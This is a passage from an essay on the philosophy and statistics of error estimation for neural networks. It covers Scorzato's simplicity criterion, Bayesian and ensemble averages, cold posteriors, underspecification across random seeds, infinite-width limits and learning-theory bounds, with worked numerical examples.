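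The rule does not set how many extra characters a model may use to gain a percentage point of accuracy. That makes it less arbitrary than criteria that add a fixed penalty for each parameter, but it also makes the frontier less useful for estimating error. Suppose the four models sort photographs into cats and dogs. A is wrong on 5% of them and D on 1%, so the two disagree on between 4% and 6%. Using this disagreement as D's error would overstate it at least fourfold. The models need to be weighted, and Scorzato accepts that to get a single prediction from the state of the art, one must choose a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. He also sees no clear way to exclude from the frontier very short theories that predict almost nothing, or the bare list of experimental reports.

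### How networks crowd the frontier

Let D be a network with 250 million weights of four digits each, which makes a billion characters. It mislabels 100 of the 10,000 photographs in a test. Suppose a developer finds 100 small changes to the weights, each of which corrects one of these mistakes and causes a new one on some other photograph. If the changes don't interfere with each other, she can apply any combination of them and get $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different networks. They all have the same length and make 100 mistakes each. Any two of them differ in which photographs they get wrong, and each correctly labels some photograph that the other mislabels, so neither is better. They all belong to the state of the art unless some quite different model beats them. Changes to a real network do interfere, but a real network also allows far more than a hundred of them, so nobody could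 list all the rivals.

A long list of rivals isn't a problem if we can calculate the range of their answers. For example, the pendulum formula with $g$ anywhere between 9.80 and 9.82 gives infinitely many models, and a one-line calculation shows that they all give a one-metre pendulum a period between 2.005 and 2.007 seconds. No such calculation exists for the answers that the rivals of D give on a new photograph.

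Worse, the rival models' answers might cover every possibility. Because of universal approximation, a flexible enough network can fit a new photograph under either label. So where D labels a photograph "cat", a developer can often train a network that labels it "dog", is exactly as long, and is about as accurate on the existing data. By the definition, this network counts as state of the art as much as D does. If she can do the same for almost any photograph, she learns from an error estimate over the whole class only that the answer might be "cat" or "dog". A is simple enough to avoid this kind of rival, because an exception for one photograph would make it visibly longer, whereas in D the exception changes some digits without adding any.

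Scorzato's argument about networks, put as a series of steps, is this:

1. An error estimate compares a model with a class of possible alternatives.
2. Accuracy on past data cannot pick out this class, because infinitely many models fit the data equally well.
3. Accuracy together with simplicity can pick it out.
4. The assumptions of a large network have no known short statement in measurable terms.
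5. So it is very difficult to identify the class for a network, and its error is hard to define as well as costly to compute.

Scorzato estimates that the assumptions specific to a traditional model take between 10 and 1,000 characters. Adding about ten models from background science brings the total to between 100 and 10,000. This seems low, because background science includes mathematics and the theory of the instruments, and the muon prediction of 2020 also relied on long tables of collider data. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, D is still a hundred times longer than the longest traditional model.

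He doesn't reject networks for being long, since there is usually no simpler model that covers the same questions, so D stays in the table. But he thinks length reduces reliability in two more ways. First, people can't review a billion assumptions, so it is hard even to say what they are assessing the reliability of. Second, when a short model fails, only a few assumptions could be at fault, whereas a network allows endless small adjustments, any of which may improve one thing and spoil another.

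### Does simplicity pick the right rivals?

The first step of the argument is too strong, because a held-out test gives the average error on i.i.d. inputs without comparing the network to any class of alternatives. *Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, an undated post from the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, makes a similar complaint. It praises Scorzato for insisting that error analysis needs assumptions, but finds it surprising that he doesn't discuss cross-validation, arguably the standard method in machine learning. In cross-validation, a developer splits the labelled data into a number of parts, for example ten, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The post adds that developers often can't even ensure that their data are i.i.d. So they still need a class of alternatives to say anything about a single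 photograph, or about photographs from a different source.

The second step is sound. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models whose outputs both match a phenomenon perfectly but whose internal structures differ, so a scientist who trusts the match may still believe something false about the structure. This causes no error in prediction as long as the outputs match everywhere, but it matters when circumstances change and only one of the models still matches the phenomenon.

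I find the third step, that simplicity can complete the selection, the hardest to accept.

 

In the 2025 paper, Scorzato offers his rule as a description of the choices on which scientists broadly agree, and he declines to justify simplicity as a guide to future success. He asks critics for a counterexample, either a model that the rule excludes and scientists rightly keep, or one that the rule keeps and scientists rightly exclude.

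One of his own test cases is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. According to the theory, anyone who claims to have been there is either part of the conspiracy or a victim of it, so no evidence can refute it. Nobody has statistics on such conspiracies that would show it to be improbable. Historians can still dismiss it because it needs an extra assumption about people who say they have lived in Bielefeld. Redefining "people" to exclude them would not help, since surveys on other subjects don't record who has lived there.

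For an error estimate, the state of the art must contain a model close to the truth, so a definition that accurately describes what scientists do is not quite enough. If someone had proposed general relativity in 1850, before astronomers noticed the drift in Mercury's orbit, it would have fitted the known observations no better than Newton's law, with much more elaborate mathematics. It would have been outdated immediately, and an error bar computed over the state of the art would have left out the theory that later proved more accurate. Scorzato recommends dropping such models from Bayesian averages because no evidence could ever favour them over every model in the state of the art. That seems too strong, and Scorzato himself wrote in 2016 that new experiments can bring an outdated theory back.

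*Position* (2026) describes simplicity as an additional assumption that selects one mechanism from several that the observations cannot distinguish. *Statistical learning theory and Occam’s razor* (2023) offers a qualified justification for preferring simplicity, but it applies to classes of hypotheses, not individual ones. On this account, a formula is more credible because the learner chose it from a restricted class, not because it is short.

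Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) raise a broader challenge in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*. They distinguish a model with few components from a model that can fit few patterns. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory behind most of the muon prediction, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. They also show that leaving out variables can mislead. The apparent effect of a child's recommended age on the price of a LEGO set can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. They conclude that simplicity is useful in some settings and harmful in others. Scorzato could reply that his rule never prefers a simple model to a more accurate one. But when two models fit equally well so far, his rule discards the more complex one, and that is the choice that matters for predicting something new.

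### Can anyone measure a "p-cat"?

The fourth step is the claim that a large network has no known short statement. The last layer of the cat-and-dog classifier produces a score $\xi_0$ between 0 and 1, and the obvious candidate for a short statement of the whole network is the one-parameter rule that answers "cat" if $\xi_0<\tfrac12$ and "dog" otherwise. If $\xi_0$ were a measurable quantity, the epistemic complexity of D would be a single line.

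Scorzato answers that $\xi_0$ indicates whether the network predicts a cat, not whether the picture shows one. He calls a picture for which the network predicts a cat a "p-cat". People can determine the colours in a picture only with limited precision. An adversarial example can look exactly like a p-cat and still have a score close to 1. Scorzato assumes that a measurable quantity cannot, with high confidence, take different values for data that nobody can tell apart. On that assumption, being a p-cat is not measurable, and the one-line statement is not a legitimate formulation of D. He doesn't claim to prove that no other short formulation exists.

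The HLRS post suggests that the 2024 argument is nearly circular, because its definition of "measurable" is almost the reverse of the definition of an adversarial example. The post also questions why a difference must be perceptible to people to count as measurable. This objection is fair, since instruments routinely measure things that nobody perceives.

Scorzato's requirement that the error bars of direct measurements have no gaps is not circular, since it applies equally to thermometers and emeralds. But it is doubtful that this requirement excludes p-cats. The classifier's score is a continuous function of the pixels, so if each pixel value can vary a little around its measured value, the score varies over an interval with no gaps. Near an adversarial example this interval may stretch from almost 0 to almost 1, but it still has no gaps. The score might still fail the requirement that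 equivalent formulations have the same precision, but even this is unclear, because an error bar in science describes likely errors, not the worst possible one. If only a tiny fraction of imperceptible changes reverse the answer, a typical small error in the pixels hardly affects the score.

A better reason to reject the one-line statement is that only D can detect p-cats. Physicists can measure $g$ with a pendulum or a falling weight, two methods that share very little. A p-cat detector needs all of D's weights, so its description contains the billion characters that the short rule was supposed to avoid. This would also be true of a network with no adversarial examples. Scorzato comes close to this argument when he discusses using networks to find features for simpler models. He warns that the network still counts toward the description's length unless such features can be measured without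 its last layer.

The post also offers a different explanation of adversarial examples, called concentration of measure. In a space with very many dimensions, most points can lie close to the border between two large regions. Suppose pictures have 10,000 pixels, each made black or white by a coin toss, and a picture counts as "light" if more than half its pixels are white. The number of white pixels has a standard deviation of 50, so even with this simple rule, changing about 50 pixels (half a percent) is enough to reverse the classification of about two thirds of the pictures. If the post is right that the same holds for every model on such inputs, adversarial examples reveal little about networks in particular. The example doesn't reproduce the full effect, though, because the share of white pixels barely changes, whereas an adversarial example moves the score from one extreme to the other.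 Real photographs are also very different from random pixels.

### Stating a network by its recipe

A developer produces the weights of D by writing a training program, supplying the data and picking a random seed, which is a number the computer uses to generate all the starting weights. If running this recipe on the same hardware always produces D exactly, then the recipe is also a complete statement of D, however much computation it takes. Scorzato holds that a few equations can be the full cause of a simulation's output even if nobody could follow the millions of operations in between.

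The program might take 100,000 characters and the seed ten, but a million photographs of 100,000 numbers each come to $10^{11}$ numbers, a hundred times the length of D. The developer could refer to the photographs by the name of an archive, but then anyone could shorten a theory by putting a long list of exceptions in an archive and naming it, and length would again mean nothing. Compressing the trained weights would also shorten D, but Scorzato knows of no way to make the standard formulation much shorter while provably keeping it measurable.

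The recipe is short when a program generates the data. Dubova and colleagues mention a network that predicts solutions of the chemical master equation, which describes random reactions between molecules. Researchers use the network because solving or simulating the equation directly takes a lot of computation. Its recipe needs only the equation, a rule for choosing the equation's parameters, the training program and the seed, so the claim that a network has no short statement is false in this case. The network's error is also well defined, at least relative to the equation, because researchers can solve or simulate the equation for a chosen input and compare the results. They can make this comparison because they know the target, not because the recipe is short.

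Dubova and colleagues suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process, including the training, and they illustrate why with polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line fits badly, a cubic fits well, and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly between the points. But a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Infinitely many polynomials of that degree pass through the points, and the fitting procedure selects a smooth one. "A smooth curve through these points" is closer to what the procedure does, and is far simpler than the count of a thousand coefficients suggests.

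A short recipe would not settle which rivals to include, because changing the seed leaves the recipe the same length and usually produces a network of about the same accuracy, which may give a different answer on a new photograph. Scorzato goes further and asks for simple training rules under which the seed and other details no longer affect the outcome.

### How far scientists agree on the class

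Scorzato says that scientists tend to agree in practice on which models to compare. The prediction of the muon's magnetic moment complicates this claim, because theorists agreed on one class of models in 2020 and a different one in 2025. In 2020 they left the lattice calculations out of their prediction, and in 2025 they used them in place of the collider data.

Agreement can also take a long time. Scorzato (2026), in *The oxidative phosphorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, examines a dispute that ran from 1961 to 1977 over how cells store the energy they get from food. He aims to explain the change of theory by accuracy and epistemic complexity alone. Suppose one model fails to explain experiment 1 and its rival fails to explain experiment 2. Supporters of each model can assume that the experiment it fails to explain was unreliable, which makes the two models equally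 accurate. Scientists can then reasonably disagree about which is simpler. As experiments accumulate, one side usually has to add many more such assumptions than the other, until the difference is beyond dispute. This account is plausible, and it implies that there may be no agreed class of models over which to estimate an error while the dispute lasts.

Climate science shows what researchers do when agreement is only partial. As Dubova and colleagues describe, forecasts combine dozens of models from different groups, and the models include many structural hypotheses about which scientists disagree. The members of such an ensemble are not independent. Groups share computer code, borrow each other's ways of representing clouds, and adjust their models to the same past observations. Suppose that the errors of $n$ models are equally large on average and that each pair has correlation $\rho$.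 The average of the models is then only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9. The spread between the models is misleading too, because it doesn't show the errors they have in common. In this example it would be about 30% smaller than the typical error of a single model.

The climate models are also not a sample from any defined set. They are the ones that research groups had the money and interest to build, and a group that contributes four versions of its model is counted four times. Climate scientists publish ranges anyway, and supplement them with judgement and other evidence. So a traditional science can produce useful error estimates without a sharply defined class of rival models, and the lack of one can't be what makes error estimation harder for neural networks.

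Climate models have an advantage over networks because established physics limits how they can differ. Modelers would exclude a climate model that created energy from nothing, however well it matched past temperatures. No comparable law for photographs of cats and dogs would rule out a network before it makes a mistake. Developers can still agree on a class by convention, such as all the networks that one training recipe produces from different random seeds. That class is easy to define and sample, but its members have even more in common than thirty related climate models, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

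## Averaging over many networks: Bayesian and ensemble estimates

Instead of drawing up a list of rival networks, a developer can consider every possible setting of the weights in one architecture and count some settings more heavily than others. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for this. The developer first chooses a prior $p(w)$, which is a probability distribution over the weights $w$ that doesn't depend on the training data $\mathcal D$. The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the data. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then an average over all the weights:

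$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw .$$

The spread of the individual predictions around this average serves as an error bar. According to Scorzato, a popular view holds that this is the right framework in principle and that its main drawback is how much computation it takes. He thinks the choices of prior and model class are problems too.

### Three networks and three priors

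Suppose only three settings of the weights are possible. For one photograph, the three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. Networks 1 and 2 give identical scores on every training photograph, and each has four times the likelihood of network 3. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the average prediction weighted by these probabilities is 0.70. The table also shows two other made-up priors.

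| Prior for networks 1, 2, 3 | Posterior | Probability of "dog" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.86, 0.11, 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Every row uses the same networks and data, but a different prior can change the answer from "dog" to "cat" and double the error bar.

More data would partly help. If the developer collects ten times as many photographs and the networks fit them equally well, the likelihood ratio of 4 becomes $4^{10}$, or about a million, and network 3 gets almost no weight under any of the three priors. But networks 1 and 2 agree on every photograph of the kind she is collecting, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The average prediction therefore settles at 0.78 under the first and third priors and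 at 0.91 under the second. To change the ratio between networks 1 and 2, she would need a labelled photograph on which they disagree.

### When data overwhelm the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior stops affecting the posterior as the number $n$ of independent observations grows. It applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters when the model class contains the truth, different parameter values give different predictions, and the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the true value. Under some smoothness conditions, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose centre and width do not depend on the prior. The centre is the parameter value that fits the data best, and the width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

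A coin that may be biased makes a good example. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, use a family of priors for which the estimated probability of heads, after $s$ heads in $N$ tosses, is

$$\frac{s+\alpha}{N+2\alpha}.$$

The prior acts like $\alpha$ imaginary heads and $\alpha$ imaginary tails. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate is 0.67 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.52 with $\alpha=50$. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the estimates are 0.700 and 0.698, which differ by less than half the posterior's standard deviation.

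If we instead toss a million different coins once each, there are as many parameters as data points. For a coin that lands heads, the estimate is 0.67 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.50 with $\alpha=50$. Adding another million coins doesn't change either number. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, a single head gives an estimate near 1 with almost no uncertainty. We could pool the tosses by assuming that the coins are similar, but that assumption is also a prior.

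Scorzato is right that the standard theorem doesn't cover a network with as many weights as training examples, although such a network isn't quite like a million separate coins, since each photograph affects many weights. The theorem also requires different parameter values to give different predictions, and a network violates this condition because swapping two units leaves its output unchanged.

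Statisticians have extended the theorem to models with very many parameters, but Scorzato points out that these extensions assume most parameters are close to zero, which depends on how one writes the model. For instance, a function that depends only on $x_1$ needs one nonzero parameter if the inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, but two if the inputs are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The choice of inputs therefore gives the prior a lasting effect.

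He also objects that the theorem keeps the model fixed while data accumulate, whereas in practice labelled data are scarce and training produces new models "at the rate of millions per second". This objection is less convincing, because the weight settings that training passes through all belong to the same class, and the Bayesian average already includes them. It does apply when developers change the architecture.

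### When the truth is outside the class

If the class doesn't contain the truth, more data can make the error bar misleadingly small, because the posterior concentrates on the member of the class that predicts the data best, even if that member predicts them poorly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a statistician considers only the values 40% and 70%. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood of 70% is more than $10^{25}$ times that of 40%. Under any reasonable prior, the statistician is then almost certain of 70% and reports an error bar close to zero, although the estimate is off by ten percentage points.

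A large network is better off than this statistician because, by universal approximation, some setting of its weights comes close to almost any function. But the likelihood is also an assumption. If a thousand training photographs are frames from one video of a dog, a likelihood that treats them as independent counts the dog a thousand times, and the posterior becomes too narrow.

Hartmann and Richter connect the choice of class to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's "problem of the reference class", which is how to decide what group a case belongs to before giving it a probability. They argue that statisticians settle this question before drawing conclusions, while deep learning leaves it to an algorithm. A Bayesian average over weights only partly returns the choice to people, because the developer picks the architecture and the prior but finds it hard to tell which functions they favour.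 *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network has so many more weights than it needs that the link between a distribution over weights and the data is unclear.

### What developers actually compute

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network of realistic size. One shortcut, variational inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often one in which each weight has its own independent normal distribution. This can distort the error bar. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) concerns cases where the error bar is too wide.

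A more common method is to train the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. This gives an ensemble of $M$ networks. If $q_m(x)$ is the probability of "dog" from network $m$, the prediction and its uncertainty are

$$\bar q(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M q_m(x),\qquad u(x)^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(q_m(x)-\bar q(x)\big)^2 .$$

In an ensemble, the training procedure takes the place of an explicit prior, because it determines which networks appear and how often.

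Grefsrud and colleagues tested ensembles, three other network methods and two traditional Bayesian methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each data point lay in a plane and belonged to one of two classes, with probabilities that depended on its distance from the centre. All six methods gave reasonably accurate probabilities where there were plenty of training points. Far outside the data, most of the network methods gave an uncertainty of about zero, when it should have been large.

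This is partly because a network built from $\max(z,0)$ eventually becomes linear along any straight line away from the data, so its score usually heads towards 0 or 1. If all the members of an ensemble head in the same direction, they agree more closely as the distance from the data grows. In the sparse outer region, the networks' probabilities almost perfectly matched the truth on one of the artificial data sets but not on another, and the ensemble's spread did not distinguish the two cases. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising from their few simple data sets, but one clear case is enough to show that agreement within an ensemble can't be trusted everywhere.

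### The dispute over cold posteriors

One could blame such failures on the approximations, and two large experiments tested whether a better calculation of the posterior would give better predictions. In the first, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew samples from the posterior by a careful random simulation. They used a 20-layer network for small colour images and another network for film reviews. They also varied a "temperature" $T$:

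$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto\big[p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T=1$. Lowering the temperature is like counting every training example $1/T$ times. In the example with three networks, $T=0.1$ would turn the likelihood ratio of 4 into about a million, even though no photographs were added.

At $T=1$ the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. They improved greatly on the images at temperatures below 0.1, and on the film reviews the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had often used low temperatures, in one case because of a programming mistake. But $T=1$ worked best on artificial data generated from the prior, where the Bayesian assumptions were true, so they suspected that the prior, the likelihood or the simulation was at fault for real data.

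*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used far more computation to study the same question. It drew its samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is guaranteed to sample from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. For the small images, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. At $T=1$ the resulting average was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. The paper traced most of the earlier trouble to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image), which doesn't fit simply into Bayes' rule.

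They also tried three families of priors on the film reviews and got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. This suggests that the architecture matters more than the prior on the weights, at least for average accuracy. The error bar on a particular review may still be more sensitive to the prior, since individual changes can cancel out in an average.

The most troubling result was on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions. The near-exact Bayesian average did worst there of all the methods compared, and under strong corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. Lowering the temperature improved its predictions on noisy images. So a much better approximation to the posterior improved predictions on images like the training data but worsened them on corrupted ones. This supports Scorzato's view that computation is not the only difficulty.

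Later work has reopened the question of temperature. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* cites 2022 research that found that the effect depends on the architecture, and that data augmentation does not explain it in every model. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied networks that learn simple video games by trial and error. In results averaged over 50 runs at each of five temperatures, it found a clear link between lower temperatures and better play. It also cites a proof that temperature makes no difference to predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. The two results are compatible, because a program that has just started to play has very little data.

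*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges unresolved controversies in the field, and in October 2026 *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* was still examining the effect of temperature in the simplest case, linear networks. Meanwhile, a developer can sensibly pick the temperature that works best on held-out data, but the evidence for the error bar then comes from those data and covers only similar inputs.

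### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the example with three networks, no amount of ordinary data could distinguish network 1 from network 2. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that this is common in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. This is a problem if the models behave differently on other data.

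Traditional models can be underspecified too. In a simple model of an epidemic, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. Epidemiologists resolve this by estimating $D$ from patients and $\beta$ from data on how people meet, whereas a developer has no independent way to measure a neural network's weights.

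To look for the same problem in networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed. They also took a larger pretrained network, BiT, and trained it further 30 times, changing only the seed and how some starting weights were set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, across copies, of the percentage of correct answers. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

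| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely helped predict its score on the corrupted images.

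The spread between copies is still small compared with the accuracy they all lose. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points. A developer who used the variation in accuracy between seeds as an error bar would have missed nearly all of this drop.

On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16.0% of the ImageNet photographs, even though their accuracies were almost identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 50.9%. When two copies disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error must be at least half the rate of disagreement. For ObjectNet, this gives a minimum error of 25% without using any labels, well below the true error of 74%.

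One can try to improve the estimate by assuming that the ratio of error to disagreement is the same on new images as on ImageNet. This predicts an ObjectNet error of 77% for ResNet-50, which is close to the true error, and 55% for BiT, whose true error was 48%. So disagreement between copies can be a useful warning. But this calculation covers only one change of data, and the assumption would fail badly for the artificial data of Grefsrud and colleagues, where ensembles agreed almost perfectly far from the training points.

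D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine and language. Ten networks that detect eye disease performed about equally on images from familiar cameras, but varied more on images from a camera type that was missing from their training. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the versions differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their answers and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

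Newer language models show the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, two seeds would then give the same answer about 62% of the time. Agreement may be better in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

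Large models can still have this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs of a language model with 35 billion weights, adapted to reason in Greek. The share of questions that the model never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%, depending on the seed. Other traits, such as the length of the reasoning, hardly changed.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted one pretrained speech recognition model with six random seeds. On held-out recordings of the kind used for training, the percentage of wrong words differed by at most 0.04 points between seeds. On Common Voice, a more varied collection of volunteers' recordings, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst. Because every run started from the same weights, the seed could affect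 only things like the order of the training data. Training on more, and more varied, recordings reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

This variation matters most for claims about a training recipe. A company that has trained one network can get a good estimate of its error on Common Voice by testing it there, whatever other seeds would have produced. But if the company has no labelled data from the setting where it will use the network, the variation matters, because it shows that the network's ordinary test score does not determine its behaviour in that setting.

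### Chains that should agree

Scientists who use Markov chain Monte Carlo also rely on random starting points. The method takes many small random steps through the possible parameter values, in such a way that it eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is one version. To check whether a simulation has run long enough, scientists start several chains in different places and calculate

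$$\hat R=\frac{\text{variance of all the samples pooled together}}{\text{average variance within a single chain}} .$$

Suppose two chains estimate the probability of "dog" for one photograph, and each fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both fluctuate around 0.9, $\hat R$ is 1. If one fluctuates around 0.9 and the other around 0.3, the pooled variance is $0.05^2+0.3^2=0.0925$, and $\hat R$ is 37. A value near 1 does not prove that the chains have converged, since all of them may have missed the same region, but scientists have long experience with such checks.

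Scorzato points out that training has no comparable rules, and the experiments with seeds show how much its outcome can depend on details. There are some warning signs, though. In the study by van der Wal and colleagues, the only two runs with unusual accuracy were also the only ones in which the training loss suddenly jumped.

Two chains are supposed to sample the same distribution, so if they disagree, the calculation is unfinished and running it longer should help. Two training runs, however, can both finish properly and still disagree, because nobody has specified a distribution that they should share. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of one, the differences between seeds grew.

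A developer can avoid this by sampling the posterior instead of training, as Izmailov and colleagues did. In their chains, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the small images. It was very large for some individual weights, but this matters less, since different weights can produce the same predictions. So the Monte Carlo rules can work for networks, but only with an enormous amount of computation. They also test only whether the samples represent the posterior, and the chains that passed this check were the same chains that predicted so poorly on corrupted images.

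### Infinitely wide networks

Mathematicians have found one case in which the Bayesian average over networks has an exact formula. Consider a network with a single layer of $N$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

and draw all the weights at random and independently, with the $v_i$ having mean 0 and variance 1. For any input, $f(x)$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes normally distributed as $N$ grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly normal, with covariance

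$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big].$$

A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The statistician Radford Neal derived the result in the 1990s, and others later extended it to deep networks. The class of models now has a short, exact definition, because $K$ contains everything the prior implies about the network's outputs.

Predictions can also be computed exactly. Suppose there is one training example, with input $x_1$ and a noise-free value $y_1$, and scale the functions so that $K(x,x)=K(x_1,x_1)=1$. If $K(x,x_1)=\rho$, the prediction at $x$ is $\rho y_1$, with variance $1-\rho^2$. At $\rho=0.6$ the prediction is $0.6y_1\pm0.8$. At $\rho=0$ the example gives no information about $x$, so the error bar is 1, the same as without the example. With $n$ examples the calculation is similar but requires solving $n$ equations.

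Finite networks lack this kind of error bar, but it has limitations. The variance $1-\rho^2$ doesn't depend on $y_1$, so a surprising observation doesn't widen the error bar unless the developer changes $K$. Class labels such as cat and dog are not normally distributed, so there is no exact formula for them and one must approximate again. A million photographs would require a table of $10^{12}$ covariances.

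The limit also leaves out much of what makes networks useful. An ordinary network adapts the units in its early layers to the task, for instance by developing units that respond to fur. In this limit, $K$ is fixed before any data are seen, and the data change only how the prediction combines the examples. The error bar therefore describes a different model from the one the developer trained. Its validity depends on whether $K$ suits the problem, so the choice of class remains an assumption even though the class is defined exactly.

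How one takes the limit also matters. If the training data are fixed, the influence of the random weights $w_i$ fades as $N$ grows. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a similar network, in which training adjusts only the $v_i$, but let the numbers of units, examples and inputs grow together. In that limit, two networks with different random $w_i$ have the same average error on ordinary data but compute very different functions. A small shift of all the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, could triple that error and leave the other network nearly unaffected. Developers usually enlarge their networks and data sets together, so this second limit is more realistic.

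## Bounds for a class of networks fixed before the data are seen

Like Bayesian statistics, learning theory starts from a class of networks and often a prior over them, but it assumes less about both. The developer fixes both before seeing the data, then calculates a bound on how far a network's error on the data can be from its average error on new inputs. The class may contain every setting of the weights that a computer can store. The developer doesn't have to assume that one of these settings is the truth, and a badly chosen prior makes the bound wider but not false.

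A bound on the average error can use any class of networks that contains the trained network, provided the developer chose the class before seeing the data. This is a strong reply to Scorzato, who doubts that anyone can identify the right rival models for a network. However, it is hard to get a bound small enough to be useful.

### One fixed network

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier $f$ is finished, and the developer then draws $n$ new labelled photographs. Let $R(f)$ be its true average error and $\hat R(f)$ the share of the new photographs that it mislabels. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample makes the network look much better than it is:

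$$\Pr\big[R(f)\ge \hat R(f)+\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the square root is $\sqrt{2.996/20{,}000}=0.0122$, or about 1.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the result is the same for a network with a trillion weights as for a straight line.

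If the classifier mislabels 1% of the sample, its true error is therefore at most 2.2%. Rare errors vary less from sample to sample, and a sharper inequality that accounts for this lowers the bound to about 1.3%.

### Paying for a choice of network

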